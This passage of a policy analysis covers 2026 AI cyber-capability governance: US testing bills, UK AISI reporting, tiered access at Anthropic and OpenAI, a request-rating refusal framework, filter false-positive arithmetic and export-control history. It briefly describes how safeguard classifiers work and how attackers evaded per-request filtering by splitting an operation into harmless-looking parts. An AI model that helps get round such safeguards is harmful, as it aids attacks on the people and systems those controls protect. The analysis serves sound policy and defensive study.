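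By December the White House had gone beyond offering tests. Its SI Force (SI stands for "super intelligence") had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They also say that a bill requiring a licence for each advanced model would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If so, the order's promise not to create a licensing system means little in practice.

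Some evidence supports this claim. In June the administration used export controls, which it later lifted, to restrict two Anthropic models. Any developer that considers refusing a voluntary test now knows that the government has other ways to restrict its product. But Hashim and colleagues make the claim in passing and give no example of a release that the White House refused. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own standards.

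The White House probably has strong influence over releases but no general legal veto. This arrangement may be worse for a developer than an open licensing system, because officials who apply pressure informally don't have to give reasons, meet a deadline or defend their decision in court. The public also loses, because outsiders can't tell whether officials asked for a delay because of a test result or for some other reason.

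### Britain's voluntary testing

AISI also depends on developers' consent, because it has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

It differs from the American framework mainly in how much it publishes. Its reports on Claude Mythos Preview and the Astra models gave the number of attempts, the success rates and the conditions that made the tests easier or harder than a real attack. A bank or hospital can use such a report to judge its own defences, but it can't use a classified score without permission to see it.

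Publication has less force than a veto, but it makes a bad result harder for a developer to ignore. The institute needs developers' goodwill to get their next models, which could make it reluctant to publish damaging results. The Zero Energy findings were not reassuring, so any such reluctance has limits.

Timing is a bigger weakness. AISI published the Zero Energy result about three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If the range was not ready before the release, a legal power to block models would not have solved this problem.

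### The comparison with drug approval

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested a stricter approach in May 2026. He said the administration was studying an order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as stephenvantran quotes him. The order Trump signed a month later did not require models to be proven safe before release.

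The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a drug company to test a new drug on people and submit the results. The company has to show that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. FDA staff then review the evidence, which takes about ten months in a standard case. The company may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

Hassett's phrase "proven safe" overstates what the FDA does, because the agency approves many drugs with serious side effects. An AI regulator that copied the FDA would weigh a model's benefits to defenders against the risk of attacks, which would be better than testing only for danger. The FDA also puts the burden of proof on the company, and this would work well for AI because the developer has the money, the model and most of the information.

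No developer could prove a strong coding model safe in the sense that Hassett's words suggest, because testing a model differs from a drug trial in two ways. A drug trial estimates how often harm occurs among patients who resemble future patients, but attackers look for whatever use of a model does the most damage, so the average harm among ordinary users is a poor guide to what attackers could do. A drug also stays the same after approval, while a new checkpoint or a better harness can make a model more capable.

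### What the four bills would require

Of the bills, the American AI Security Act comes closest to a compulsory version of the June order. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and secures sensitive government systems, access to a covered model before release and again after a substantial modification. They would also have to hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review and could extend it by another 30.

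Developers would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. But they could deploy if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Under the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July, the largest developers would each hire a private, independent verification organisation with a government licence and access to unredacted company records at any time. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary for a possible emergency order, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Secretary could then suspend or restrict development (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

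"Imminent" is hard to apply to cyber capability. A model that writes zero-day exploits is dangerous once an attacker has it, but before release there may be no attacker or target to identify. Outside an emergency, the developer would decide whether to release the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised this in the July version of the bill. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep stricter laws. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three they compare, because it has no binding federal safety standards.

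Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use private verification organisations, but it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without government approval.

Of the proposals for government testing, the SAFE AI Act would involve public officials most closely in AI companies' work. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capability. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the emergency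 power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

| Bill | Who tests | Who can stop a release | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The NSA, through its recommendations, if it meets its deadline | After the Commerce Department writes regulations |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Private organisations with a government licence | The Commerce Department, if the model is dangerous | Once the department has licensed enough testers |
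| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | A new Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | Once the regulator and its testers are in place |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |

Testing before internal use matters because a model can cause harm before its release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used an unreleased model, so a review that began shortly before public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Of the four bills, the SAFE draft addresses testing before internal use most directly.

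If the testing agency were too overworked to reach a decision, the American AI Security Act would let a model be released once time ran out, while the MONITOR Act would hold it back. Neither outcome would depend on whether the model was dangerous, so the effectiveness of both bills rests on the quality of the testing body.

Some developers now accept, at least in principle, that the government should have the power to block models. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent safety tests and a government power to block models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Six weeks earlier Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER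 Act and would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Amodei's later proposal sounds stronger, but it is an outline, and its strength would depend heavily on the standard the government had to meet before blocking a model.

### After the midterm elections

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

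Democrats still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the use of prolonged debate to prevent a vote. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

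Trump's position is hard to predict. In September he dismissed AI executives' calls for regulation, but his administration has since pressed developers to hire auditors. The SAFE draft and the American AI Security Act each have a Republican sponsor, Maloy and Lawler respectively, so neither is a purely Democratic bill. But Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

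Senate negotiators had their own draft in September, which would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The newer bills leave out the override, which may make Republicans who want one national standard less likely to support them. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. House Democrats have not settled whether a special AI panel or the existing committees will lead.

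### Is compulsory review worth the delay?

The case for mandatory testing is that a voluntary system works only while every developer agrees to take part, and the developer most likely to refuse is one that expects a bad result or is rushing to catch up with a rival. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups told senators that the companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Mandatory testing also helps a cautious developer, because its competitors have to wait as well.

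For defenders, the most serious objection to testing is that it delays their access to new models. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software, the hospital's suppliers cannot use the model while it is under review. A full review under the American AI Security Act could take 60 days. That is a third of the defenders' head start if open-weight models are six months behind, and a larger share if the gap is smaller.

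Much of this problem comes from the order in which people get access. Under the June framework, the government has the model for 30 days before trusted partners get access. Officials could let a small group of software makers and infrastructure operators use the model under supervision while the tests continue. Partners could leak or misuse what they find, but this would preserve most of the head start. The review would then mainly delay the public release, and the defensive case for early public access is weaker.

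Repeated reviews would be harder to manage. The bill requires another review after a "substantial modification", which might include a new checkpoint like Mythos Preview's. If five developers each submitted a new or heavily modified model every two months, the NSA would receive 30 a year. If each review took 30 days, the agency would have two or three models under review at a time, or about five if it always took the extension. A well-staffed agency could manage that. A narrow definition of "substantial" would reduce the work, but it would also exempt some of the most important changes from review.

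### Who could do the testing

CAISI is not ready for this workload. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had a budget of $10 million and no leader. Even if it spent its whole budget on specialists at $250,000 each, it could employ only 40, and they would have to cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking. Computing costs are a smaller obstacle, at least for cyber tests.

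The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually sceptical of regulation, judged this to be well above the centre's forecast costs. But money alone would not let CAISI hire experienced testers quickly, because AI companies and security firms want the same people.

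Gottheimer prefers the NSA partly because of this shortage. He argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Clearances matter because the government's benchmark is classified and a tester may need to know which weaknesses foreign spies are already using. The NSA has plenty of cleared staff who understand hacking.

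The agency also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, so it could use the zero-days that a new model finds. A law giving it early access to every frontier model would need a firm rule on when it must report those flaws to the software makers. Such a law would probably also make the test results more secret, although AISI's experience suggests that publication is one of the main benefits of government testing.

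Private verifiers could add staff faster than a government department, but Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market for them to take years to set up. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose and hire its own verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. The government could withdraw a lax verifier's licence, but only if somebody in government knew enough to notice the problem. Private testing would reduce CAISI's work, but a competent public body would still be needed.

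Political pressure threatens all these arrangements. Congress has not formally authorised CAISI, so a Commerce Secretary can easily reorganise it or change its priorities. The SAFE draft would also let the Secretary, whom the President can dismiss, decide whether to block a model. An administration could delay a model from a company that had criticised it, or rush through one from a friendly company. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this had happened, as they did in the June dispute with Anthropic.

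Congress could reduce that risk by giving the head of the testing body a fixed term, requiring written reasons for each decision to block a release, and letting developers appeal to a court. The SAFE draft's sponsors promise due process. These protections would take time to use, but they would be better than the present system, in which a company under White House pressure has no formal decision to appeal.

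### Watching first

Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, advise policymakers to watch before legislating. There is a decent argument for this, since the June framework is only months old and a law written now could lock in immature testing methods. Congress might also learn that developers nearly always follow the testers' advice, in which case a veto would add little.

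The testing system is difficult to oversee because its threshold is classified and only the companies and the government see the results. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to submit their strongest models for testing and requiring the testers to publish a summary of each result. This would not involve creating a licensing system, and Congress could then compare what the testers recommended with what the developers did.

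Waiting is also risky, and the SAFE draft already delays most of its duties until 18 months after enactment. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in that period. The trend may not last, but the testers will need most of those months to hire staff and build new cyber ranges, whether or not Congress gives them a veto.

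## Limiting who may use the strongest capabilities

Under tiered access, a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the general public. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such systems and wrote most of the rules themselves. Critics say the rules slow down defenders while attackers go elsewhere.

### How tiered access works

The general public gets a version of the model with classifiers, which are programs that flag requests and answers that look dangerous. The developer can then refuse a flagged request or send it to a weaker model. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, a less capable Claude Opus model answers it, while approved users of Mythos get the stronger model's answer.

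Anthropic deliberately makes the filter on its generally available models strict. These models "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), but anyone can still use them to review code, patch known flaws or look for flaws in their own source code.

If the filter repeatedly blocks a security professional's work, they can apply for a version with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show a government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. Organisations must supply their legal name, address and registration number. A company that wants to test its own systems by attacking them must also name its testing team, show that the team is competent, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

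An approved account is worth stealing, so the developers also set security rules for members. OpenAI requires individual members to log in with a physical security key. Anthropic asks organisations in its higher tiers to run background checks and allow access only from devices they control.

After approval, the developer watches for abuse. Anthropic normally retains members' data for this purpose, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. But some organisations are exempt from data retention when they use its strongest models, and the exemption carries over into the programme. With those members, Anthropic must rely more on the original vetting and on automatic blocks.

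A developer can also give customers a model's results without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's Claude Security runs Mythos 5 over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches, but the customer can't give Mythos its own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A hospital supplier that only wants its software fixed loses little under this arrangement, but a penetration tester loses most of the benefit because the work requires trying one thing after another.

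### The tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2026, Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group through Project Glasswing. It gave the model to large technology companies and over 40 other organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously let vetted teams use weaker models with fewer blocks.

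The merged programme has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating intrusions, analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply for it, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews applicants for this tier together with the US government. No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data.

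OpenAI's first programme was Trusted Access for Cyber. By May it had given access to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. Individuals can normally apply only for Blue. Even Red members need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI introduced in November and trained to stay within the scope its users set.

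Both companies have published figures on what their tiers change. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage attack exercises, with five attempts at each. Without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they stopped 46, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6% success rate with no safeguards, practically the same as 34 out of 50. For attacks like these, the main protection left at the Red Team tier is the vetting and monitoring of users. The exercises don't measure how often the safeguards stop honest defensive work.

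In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reports how often its models answered advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them in its public form and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, answered 95.0%. Blue therefore hardly helps a researcher who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. OpenAI designed Blue for more routine work, such as malware analysis, which these figures don't cover. But OpenAI says the standard safeguards generally still apply to Blue members on its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

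### Rating a request by its content

The simplest filter bans whole topics, such as writing exploits. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that topic bans obstruct defenders and still let through attackers who disguise their purpose. In one example, three frontier models refused one request and complied with another, although the two asked for identical actions and differed only in their opening words. Most of the researchers work at Irregular, and AISI funded part of the work.

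Their framework ignores the user's stated purpose and rates the technical content of the request on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Four levels, from almost none to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How likely and severe the harm is, including how far it could spread and how hard it would be to detect or reverse | Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic |
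| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer shows | Four levels, from a novice's to that of an expert with ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Four levels, from negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request | Five levels, from extremely rare to extremely common |

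Suppose a user asks a model to check a private program. Finding typing errors in the code contributes almost nothing to an attack, and searching for common security flaws contributes a little. If the model also writes an exploit for each flaw, it does the main technical work of an attack. If it then finds vulnerable machines and runs the exploit on them, it does nearly all the work.

A developer estimates the danger of an answer by combining the harm an attack would do with how much the answer raises the attack's chance of success. Technical complexity matters because an answer a novice could find with a search engine does little to raise that chance. The developer estimates the defensive value from the benefit of one answer and how often defenders ask for it. Linder and colleagues calculate danger and defensive value differently because a few attacks cause most of the harm, while the benefits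 build up over many ordinary requests.

One example compares two requests for instructions on making a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a type of network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both requests in the same category. Under the new framework, the Windows request has low risk and is quite common among honest users, while the network device request has medium risk, needs an expert and is quite uncommon. A developer could reasonably let its model answer only the Windows request.

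The framework doesn't determine which requests a developer should answer. A very cautious developer might answer only those with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It could be more permissive with users whose identity it has verified, which Linder and colleagues suggest as a next step.

Experts rated the requests by hand, sometimes disagreed, and judged frequency partly from their own work experience. A filter for millions of requests would need automatic ratings, a problem the researchers do not solve. They also acknowledge that rating each request alone lets an attacker divide an operation into parts that look harmless, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did with Claude.

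### Why a good filter stops mostly honest users

Even an accurate filter makes most of its mistakes by blocking honest users, because they far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a developer receives a million security requests, 1% of them malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests but wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones. The filter would miss 500 malicious requests and block 49,500 legitimate ones.

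The filter stops 9,500 of the 10,000 malicious requests and 49,500 of the 990,000 legitimate ones. Only about 16% of the 59,000 requests it stops are malicious. Defenders would be right to complain that the filter is usually wrong when it stops a request, even though it stops 95% of malicious requests.

Vetting lets the developer switch the filter off for many honest users. Suppose vetted users now send 80% of the legitimate requests. Some attackers will also pass the vetting, so the result depends on how many do.

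| Arrangement | Legitimate requests stopped | Malicious requests let through | Malicious share of what the filter stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for everyone | 49,500 | 500 | 16% |
| Vetting that admits 1% of malicious requests | 9,900 | 595 | 49% |
| Vetting that admits 10% of malicious requests | 9,900 | 1,450 | 46% |

With careful vetting, 39,600 more legitimate requests succeed, along with 95 more malicious ones. If vetting is careless, nearly three times as many malicious requests succeed as before. This calculation also gives every malicious request equal weight, but a state-backed group with a convincing front company is more likely to pass vetting than a teenager with a borrowed ID, and could do more damage.

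Identity checks also let a developer judge a person's whole record instead of one request. An honest user who makes 20 requests has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so banning people after one alarm would remove most honest heavy users. But that user has only about a 0.3% chance of five or more false alarms, while someone who made 20 malicious requests would almost certainly trigger at least five alarms. In practice, the two are harder to tell apart, because an honest penetration tester may trigger the same false alarm all day and an attacker can mix in harmless questions. Still, a ban is much more effective if the banned person can't simply open a new account.

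### What defenders did with the head start

Restriction is meant to leave fewer capable attackers and to give defenders time to fix flaws.

Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these vulnerabilities were critical or high in severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The partners' total comes from only 33 reports, and the partners did not all classify their findings in the same way.

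Repairs have lagged far behind. Developers had released just over 9,300 patches by October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. That is about 7% of the number of flaws, although one patch can fix several. Open-source projects had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them by 22 May. In September the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes and calculated that only 9.8% of Glasswing's findings had reached a project's maintainers.

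Organisations with large security teams did much better. Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox after a scan with Mythos Preview, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. OpenAI also reports better results for its scanning tool, Codex Security, saying that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed by June.

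These totals depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds the data odd, objects to the lack of detail, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right on the last point, restricting Mythos protects less than Anthropic claims. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Companies like Mozilla did get a head start, but much of the software that everyone else depends on remained unpatched.

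### Do the limits hurt defenders more than attackers?

In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer and chief information security officer of the security company Aisle, acknowledges the case for access controls, though she takes the other side. She writes that elite government hackers already have the skills, but a strong model could put years of expertise within reach of many more people. Access controls, she grants, can slow this down and raise attackers' costs.

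She objects that security teams need the same capability, because they can't judge how urgent a flaw is without understanding how someone would attack it. In her view, policymakers wrongly assume that both sides start out roughly equal, when defenders are short of time, people and money. She compares the limits with the 1990s controls on encryption, which she says mainly delayed defenders. She argues that regulators should ask whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers, instead of whether a tool could help an attacker at all.

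That is a better test, but tiered access could pass it by serving defenders first. The encryption comparison is also weak, since encryption software protects its user's data and can't break into someone else's network. Baloo's objection is strongest where vetting is slow. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. A team facing an intrusion can't wait that long, although a qualifying applicant gets the lower tier during the review.

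Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that frontier cyber capabilities should be widely available in closed models, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. He expects attackers to avoid closed models, where dedicated teams would watch and block them, and to use open-weight models that are only months behind.

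The evidence partly supports him. The ARTEX operator switched to other models after running into Anthropic's safeguards, but the 2025 espionage group used Claude despite the monitoring. Safeguards also have some value if they drive an attacker to a weaker model.

Saxe also wants monitoring, so he and Anthropic disagree mainly about who should get access by default. He would let people use the model until they abuse it, while Anthropic vets them first. The choice depends on how much damage someone can do before the developer notices. Some ARTEX intrusions succeeded within hours, so monitoring that takes a day to catch an attacker would be too slow. This is a good reason to vet people before giving them a model that can carry out whole attacks, but a much weaker reason to restrict malware analysis or the checking of reported flaws.

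Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told CyberScoop that he doubts the delay from limiting access justifies the burden on law-abiding defenders, because it won't last "five to ten years" (*Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*). A few months can be enough to patch a browser, but not to replace old equipment in a water plant.

A restriction also has to keep unauthorised users out. Bloomberg News reported in April that several unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, when the company had approved only a few dozen organisations. Admitting more defenders is fairer, but each new member adds accounts that someone could steal or share. Theft of the model's weights would be worse, because the developer could not cut off the thief's access by closing an account.

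### Who is left out

Independent penetration testers generally can't get access to the attack-testing tier at either company, however experienced they are. Small testing firms can apply to Anthropic, but those without a recognised accreditation or similar credential need at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Firms also need separate approval to use the programme for client work, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely. These limits also affect small companies and local authorities, which often hire outside security firms instead of employing specialists.

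The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports a complaint from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's figure of 2.0% for advanced requests suggests that the complaint has some merit.

Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, already receive more AI-generated reports of flaws than they can check. Baloo mentions that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, announced a month's break from reviewing such reports to return to development. Giving more people a strong flaw-finding model adds to this work unless they also send a tested fix. Access is a smaller problem for maintainers, since they can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic offers eligible projects free scans and has set aside $35 million in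 credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

Foreign organisations depend on American decisions for access. If a European grid operator applied for Specialized Access, Anthropic would review the application with the US government. Under an October version of its rules, Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share the capability. These concerns are sensible, but the arrangement leaves allied countries with little say. After European banks failed to get Mythos, the French developer Mistral began building its own model. The American ban on foreign users in June gave other countries another reason to want their own models.

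### Should companies or the law decide?

At present the companies decide who gets access, and the US government helps decide for Anthropic's top tier. A rejected applicant can apply to Anthropic again after seven days, but the programme's rules describe no appeal to an outside body. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which leaves a great deal to the company's judgement. Both companies sell security tools, so they may have to decide on applications from competitors. Nothing suggests that either has rejected an applicant for being a competitor, but outsiders would struggle to find out.

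Company control does have the advantage of speed. OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers in August and has since changed which models each tier gives access to. A legislature would have struggled to make such changes in that time. Developers are also the first to see misuse. A government office that licensed every user would be slow and would probably favour large organisations with legal departments.

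Bank customer checks offer a better approach. The law specifies what banks must verify and which records they must keep, but the bank decides whether to open an account. A similar law could require developers to vet anyone who gets a model without its safeguards against cyberattack misuse, answer applications within a fixed time, and give reasons for a refusal. Unlike a voluntary programme, it would also bind developers that would otherwise sell this access without checking buyers.

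The law could also let developers warn each other about people they have removed. Without such warnings, someone whom Anthropic removes for an attack can apply to OpenAI the next day. But a researcher wrongly named in a warning could lose access everywhere at once, so the law would have to provide a quick and independent appeal.

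## Export controls and agreements between states

A developer can protect only its own models by vetting users. Governments can also stop developers from supplying models to foreigners, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. China has drafted its own controls. An earlier attempt to control hacking tools, which began in 2013, shows how easily such rules can obstruct the people who repair software.

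### How an export control works

An export control bars companies from sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. The government usually publishes a list that describes each controlled item in technical terms. Exporters whose product matches an entry check whether the destination, buyer and intended use require a licence. Many routine exports are exempt. For the rest, the exporter applies for a licence, and officials grant it, attach conditions or refuse it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs this system for dual-use items. Deliberate violations can be punished by up to 20 years in prison.

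Without changing the list, BIS can also require an individual company to get a licence for a particular product. It does this by sending the company an "is-informed" letter, which can take effect immediately, without a public draft or comment period.

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, American rules treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A laboratory in California may therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer on its staff can work on a controlled design. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or to publicly available information.

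The United States first tried to put AI models on the export control list in January 2025, when the Biden administration, days before leaving office, issued a rule on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes faced near-total restrictions, and the rest faced limits on the computing power they could import. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, but the underlying law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, remained in force.

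### The controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including Russia but not China, that agree on common control lists for weapons and dual-use goods. It succeeded the committee that coordinated Western restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc. Members decide by consensus, and each government then puts the decisions into its own law.

In December 2013 the members added an entry on "intrusion software". European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents, and the members wanted to control those sales. They defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It also had to either extract or alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that the program executes instructions from outside.

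The entry controlled products that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, such as the console from which a police force runs its spyware. It also controlled the technology for developing intrusion software. In export law, "technology" includes the information someone needs to develop a product, so this control could apply to an email or a conversation. The entry didn't control intrusion software itself, so a victim who carried an infected laptop across a border did not become an exporter.

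The definition also described ordinary exploits. Many exploits make a program execute instructions from outside, and often must defeat a protective measure to do so. A researcher who sent a foreign software maker a new exploit to prove that a flaw was real might therefore be exporting controlled technology.

BIS published a draft of the American rule in May 2015. It would have required companies to get a licence to export to any country except Canada. BIS also proposed to refuse licences by default for products that had or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence on a machine.

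Security companies and researchers sent more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. Its engineers discussed flaws with colleagues of other nationalities by email, in code reviews and in person, and any of these exchanges could count as an export under the deemed-export rule. Makers of penetration-testing tools objected that the entry covered their products as well as spyware. Incident responders said they couldn't wait weeks for permission before sending a foreign victim an analysis of an attack in progress.

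The uncertainty also affected defensive work in other countries. In 2015, HP withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of dealing with export licences in time. Researchers at the contest win prizes for demonstrating flaws, which the organisers then report to manufacturers.

The US government abandoned the draft and asked the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate. In December 2017 they agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. These exemptions let people report a flaw to those responsible for fixing it and analyse it with them, and exchange necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it. The members also narrowed the entry on products and excluded tools that only deliver software updates with the owner's permission.

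BIS issued its new rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule controls the same kinds of items but adds an exemption that lets companies export them to most countries without a licence. The exemption excludes embargoed countries and is narrower for China, Russia and other countries that raise security concerns, especially when the customer is a government. Exporters also can't use the exemption if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's permission.

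### Lessons for drafting

The condition about permission fixes the main fault of the 2013 definition, which was that it described techniques that both attackers and defenders use. Exporters can seldom tell from a product's code who the buyer is or what they want it for, but they can often find this out in other ways.

The drafters also wrote the exemptions too late. The exemption for disclosure came four years after the original entry, and the United States had no working rule for more than eight years. If the drafters had asked a few incident responders to apply the text to a normal week's work, they would probably have found the problem before publication.

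Most frontier models appear to fall outside the Wassenaar entry. A general-purpose model isn't "specially designed" to generate intrusion software, even if it does so well. A model trained for penetration testing comes closer to meeting that definition, as does ARTEX, but American export rules generally exclude software that its author has published for anyone to download. An exploit that a model writes for a foreign user might count as controlled technology, in which case the exemptions for disclosure and incident response would matter. If governments broadened the entry to cover general-purpose models, they would repeat the mistake of 2015 on a larger scale.

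### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 through a letter to a single company, Anthropic. The letter, sent on 12 June under the 2018 Act and its regulations, required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. This included foreigners in the United States, among them Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

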